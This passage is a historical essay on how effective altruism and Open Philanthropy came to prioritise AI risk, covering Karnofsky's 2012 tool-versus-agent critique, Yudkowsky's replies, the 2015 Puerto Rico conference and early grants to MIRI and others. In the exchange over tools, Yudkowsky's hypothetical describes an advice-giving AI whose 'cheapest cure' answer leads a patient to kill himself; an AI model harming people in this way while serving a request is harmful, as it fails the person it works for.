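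Oversampling matters less for the question of causes, because many people recruited from other sources also supported work on existential risk. Support was 45.5 per cent among people who came through the LessWrong link, 40 per cent among those who came from the movement's Facebook group and 34 per cent among those the organisers contacted personally. Hurford and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the difference is statistically significant. They also invited 200 randomly chosen members of the Facebook group. Only 28 replied, too few to be strong evidence, but 39 per cent of them supported the cause.

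### Yudkowsky or Oxford?

One writer in the movement has called existential risk reduction "solely a product of Eliezer Yudkowsky". The writer argued that poverty would have become a cause even without Peter Singer, because other philosophers were making similar arguments, but that existential risk depended on one tireless promoter. The writer also thought that even effective altruists who worried about other existential risks had mostly accepted Yudkowsky's arguments about the far future and doubted only the part about AI.

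Ryan Carey, the co-creator of Felicifia, gave Oxford more credit in his 2022 response to Anthis's history. He argued that the Oxford group built most of the movement's key institutions in its first decade, with GiveWell second. The rationalists supplied many key ideas and introduced many key people, but the organisations they ran mostly served their own community. Carey ranked his own forum only third or fourth. Anthis agreed that Oxford had done more than Felicifia, though he thought the movement's origins were more scattered than most people believe.

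Carey may be right about the institutions, but that would not settle where the concern about AI came from. Giving What We Can dealt only with global poverty when it began. The appeal that the contest entrant copied in 2010 is about mosquito nets, tuberculosis and parasitic worms. Another commenter on Kaufman's post said MacAskill was "definitely a longtermist in 2012", meaning that he gave great weight to the long-term future. The commenter did not think MacAskill had mentioned this in his introductory book, *Doing Good Better*. If the commenter is right, some of Oxford's organisers took the far future seriously before they said much about it to newcomers.

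They could have got that concern from Bostrom, who worked at the same university, without reading Yudkowsky. In his Rutgers thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) broadened Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste, arguing that what matters most is the path our descendants follow over millions, billions and trillions of years. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) named Bostrom and Beckstead as predecessors in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Philosophers tend to cite other philosophers, so this is only modest evidence about whose writing first persuaded them.

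But neither argument leads specifically to AI. Beckstead thought that a small, lasting improvement in people's values might be much easier to achieve than preventing a catastrophe. Someone who accepted his thesis could reasonably work on pandemics, or on spreading better values. The case for AI also needed the claim that machine intelligence would determine how the future went. Muehlhauser credited MIRI and FHI jointly with the research on this claim, and Bostrom was then organising much of it into a book. Yudkowsky had proposed the remedy, Friendly AI research.

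The route through Bostrom partly overlapped with Yudkowsky's. FHI had sponsored the blog on which Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences, and Beckstead belonged to the LessWrong circle by the time he finished his thesis. In July 2014, Bostrom's *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014) built on a talk Beckstead had given that morning at an effective altruism conference at All Souls College, Oxford. Without Yudkowsky, effective altruists at Oxford would probably still have come to care about the far future, but it is much less likely that so many people in the movement would have supported work on AI by 2014.

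## Why did Open Philanthropy take up AI risk, and what did its money change?

In 2012, while effective altruism was still taking shape, Holden Karnofsky advised donors not to fund the Singularity Institute. Four years later he made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy. He explained the change in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), and readers can check parts of his account against older documents.

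Karnofsky first heard the case in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from people such as Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman. They pointed him to Bostrom's argument about existential risk and told him AI was an especially important example. He accepted that AI could transform society and that nothing guaranteed a powerful system would share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge the rest, so he looked at who agreed. Few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute, and many he talked to found its views silly. He concluded that experts probably had strong counterarguments, though he did not know what they were.

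In 2010, Karnofsky wrote that AI was a serious subject but that the Singularity Institute was a weak place to give. He told GiveWell's readers that he knew the topic at the time only from two blogs and from talking to Vassar. He looked into it more closely in 2011, the year of his call with Tallinn. GiveWell was then starting to consider charities whose results it could not easily measure, and more people were asking him about donating to the institute.

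### The 2012 critique

Karnofsky published his full critique only on LessWrong, because he thought everyone interested would see it there. His best-known objection was that the institute had overlooked "tool" AI. A tool such as Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. An "agent" would make the same kind of calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually leave out the second step, as they did in nearly all existing software. A very capable tool could then help people work out how to build a safe agent, which might make the institute's earlier theories unnecessary.

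The institute was preparing for someone to launch an agent based on a theory that nobody could test first. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the theory. He thought the institute's work would most likely have no effect, but that if it had any, it would make extinction more likely.

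Yudkowsky replied that an AI that only gives advice still has to choose which advice to give, so its designers must still specify what makes an answer good. In an example he took from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him he will certainly die soon, so he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky added that people could not check every answer, such as a DNA sequence that supposedly cures cancer. He concluded that a safe tool would need much the same specialists as a safe agent. He also pointed out that plenty of software already acts without asking, including car stability control and share-trading programs.

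Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, added that if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could still build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this argument, and thought security measures would help more than the institute's theory, because a programmer reckless enough to launch an agent for the sake of power would not slow down to use the theory. Yudkowsky showed that tools could be dangerous. But Karnofsky had claimed only that they were much safer than agents, which Yudkowsky did not entirely deny.

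Karnofsky's second complaint concerned Pascal's mugging. Supporters often told him that the institute's goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this argument, but so did Vassar and Yudkowsky, and the term "Pascal's mugging" came from the institute, so on this point he disagreed with the donors. He and the institute did disagree about the standard of comparison. Muehlhauser argued that the institute compared well with other groups working on AI risk, while Karnofsky wanted to compare it with every charity that asks for money.

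Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was competent. Its staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on the theory they said was urgent. The 2009 theft bothered him too. People had cited Peter Thiel to him as an impressive supporter, but he had found no statement by Thiel endorsing the institute's specific views, and judged from Thiel's talks that Thiel probably disagreed with them.

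Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed with the complaints about past competence. He said the institute was already making changes, many of them recommended in a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. Yudkowsky admitted that he had been unable to run the organisation and had known it.

Karnofsky told donors that withholding money from the institute would probably help its mission more than giving it. But in the same post he called reducing extinction risks a promising area for philanthropy, and he put it on the agenda of GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy. He suggested that donors committed to the cause set money aside for other groups that might come along.

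### The experts who had no rebuttal

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have reasons for dismissing those concerns. In January 2014 he and his staff began a short investigation of the subject. They published notes of conversations with three senior computer scientists, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of a leading AI textbook. By June, Karnofsky guessed that researchers were neglecting a problem they could usefully work on.

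Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the next month. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Russell publicly agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. None of the researchers he read made the argument he had made about tools and agents, so he stopped thinking that this argument could explain their lack of interest.

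He then waited for a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit co-founded by Tallinn, was organising in Puerto Rico. The conference, held from 2 to 5 January 2015, brought together AI researchers from universities and companies with experts in economics, law and ethics. Reporters could not attend, and participants agreed not to share one another's statements without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Two people attended for Open Philanthropy. In March, Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update", meaning it had changed the organisation's view considerably.

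After the conference, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Karnofsky recognised that the wording was too broad for a signature to count as endorsing Bostrom's argument. But in its 2015 report on AI risk, Open Philanthropy counted the letter in favour of the cause whether or not the signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI. If they did, that was a reason to take the danger seriously. If they did not, they had signed without engaging with the question, which was a reason to worry that experts were neglecting it. The second inference is weak, because people sign broad letters for many reasons.

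The reception of the book and the conference also depended partly on the earlier campaigners. Bostrom had worked alongside Yudkowsky's circle for years, and Tallinn had come to the subject by reading Yudkowsky. They had found a way to get researchers to listen to the argument. Still, Karnofsky had been waiting for an expert to refute it, and he thought that a book and a conference this prominent should have drawn a strong rebuttal if one existed.

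Advances in AI also weakened Karnofsky's objection about tools. He came to think that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. His idea of a tool also depended on showing users its reasoning, but deep learning, which trains large networks on data, produced systems whose workings people could not easily inspect. In 2012 he had considered both problems possible but unlikely.

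During 2015 Karnofsky also came to expect powerful AI sooner. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he gave at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative" AI would arrive within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely overall, since he expected people to take precautions. His case rested on the size of the possible harm and on how few people were working to prevent it.

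### How far to trust his account

Karnofsky called his changing social circle a factor, but "a relatively minor one". Nick Beckstead, who had argued with him under GiveWell's 2010 post, had since worked at FHI and was now his colleague and housemate. Karnofsky acknowledged that some of his exposure to other people's views came through Beckstead, but said he had little social contact with the rest of the movement.

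People are poor judges of how much their friends influence them, and a funder has a reason to describe his decisions as responses to evidence. The change he ranked as most important was in what he thought experts believed, and even that came partly through friends in machine learning. But he published his doubts in 2012, his tentative change of mind in June 2014 and his reaction to the conference in March 2015, so he did not invent the sequence afterwards. It is harder to know how much each cause influenced him.

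Karnofsky's opinion mattered because Open Philanthropy deliberately gave its leaders a large say in where the money went. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) called his change from sceptic to advocate "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund both AI risk and effective altruist organisations.

### The first large sums

Elon Musk made the first very large gift. On 15 January 2015, ten days after the conference ended, the Cambridge centre CSER (2015) announced that he was giving the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute for research on safe and beneficial AI. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), adding that he agreed with them.

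Nearly 300 applicants asked for a share of the first $6 million. Open Philanthropy thought good proposals would go unfunded, so it added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total. That summer the Future of Life Institute (2015) announced about $7 million for 37 teams. One award, of £1 million, went jointly to FHI and CSER, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

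The table lists these two gifts and some of the larger grants that followed. The dates and amounts come from Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* (2015), Open Philanthropy's page on its first MIRI grant and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, and *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

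| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10,000,000 |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,500,000 |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3,750,000 over three years |
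| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $2,652,500 over two years |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $7,703,750 |

Open Philanthropy made the first MIRI grant despite "strong reservations". Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics helped review five recent results that MIRI had chosen. Open Philanthropy's staff summed up the output as roughly what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they lacked the time to discuss the work at length.

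Open Philanthropy therefore gave the smaller sum instead of $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave that much partly because so few people were qualified to judge the research, and partly to recognise that MIRI had been writing about how to give AI the right values since 2001. It increased its support the next year after an outstanding machine learning researcher praised one of the five results, although most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical. By then Open Philanthropy was aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget, a share Thiel may have covered in 2010.

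### Did the money matter more than the ideas?

MIRI had been making its argument for fifteen years, but it spent only $1.65 million in 2015, according to Open Philanthropy's page on its first grant to the institute. In its report on the cause that year, Open Philanthropy put FHI's annual budget at about $1 million. Musk's gift alone could have paid for both institutes for almost four years, and Open Philanthropy's grant to Russell's centre at Berkeley could have paid for two more. On this view, many ideas attract a few enthusiasts, but AI risk became a field because two very rich funders started paying people to work on it.

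Open Philanthropy could also influence opinion within effective altruism. By 2016 Karnofsky wanted to fund the movement's growth, and put Beckstead in charge of that work. A group that hopes for a grant has a reason to emphasise the causes its funder prefers. In its account of the Future of Life Institute grant, Open Philanthropy noted that applicants have an incentive to present their work favourably, and said it had sometimes learned of problems later than it wanted.

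The field had few other sources of money. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Musk was now concentrating on OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI research company, and that he knew of no other private funder of similar size focused on the risks. So without Open Philanthropy, the field would probably have been much smaller in the years after 2015.

But about two-fifths of respondents to the 2014 survey already supported work on AI risk, more than a year before Open Philanthropy's first grant in the table. When Karnofsky was still planning most of Open Philanthropy's AI grants, he observed that most organisations focused on the problem already had ties to effective altruism. The movement also influenced Open Philanthropy, which said that GiveWell's staff had talked to MIRI for years partly because GiveWell's audience was so interested in MIRI. Open Philanthropy later credited those conversations with helping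 to make AI a focus area.

Open Philanthropy's staff came from the same circles. Beckstead led the investigation of the first MIRI grant with help from Daniel Dewey, who had been a research associate at the Singularity Institute before FHI hired him. Muehlhauser, who had answered the 2012 critique on the institute's behalf, was a research analyst at GiveWell by 2015. This is good evidence that the ideas reached the funder through people who already held them. The overlap also made the later agreement between Open Philanthropy and the movement less informative, since Karnofsky had decided to give more weight to the opinions of a community he was about to help fund.

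The funding and the wider interest in AI risk also shared some causes. *Superintelligence*, the open letter and the advances in deep learning all came before Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority. They had changed the mind of a man who had doubted the case for years, so they probably also persuaded other effective altruists, including some who never applied for a grant. If support for the cause rose along with the grants after 2015, that alone would not show that the grants caused the rise. The grants of 2019 and 2020 make up about 71 per cent of the MIRI money in the table, which does not fit a story in which money for Yudkowsky's institute came first and belief followed.

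The money had a clearer effect on the kind of research people did. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI's mathematical work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Russell's centre eleven times as much as it gave MIRI. It wanted leading machine learning researchers to take charge of the problem, whereas Yudkowsky had hoped to recruit a small team of exceptional people to solve it outside the universities.
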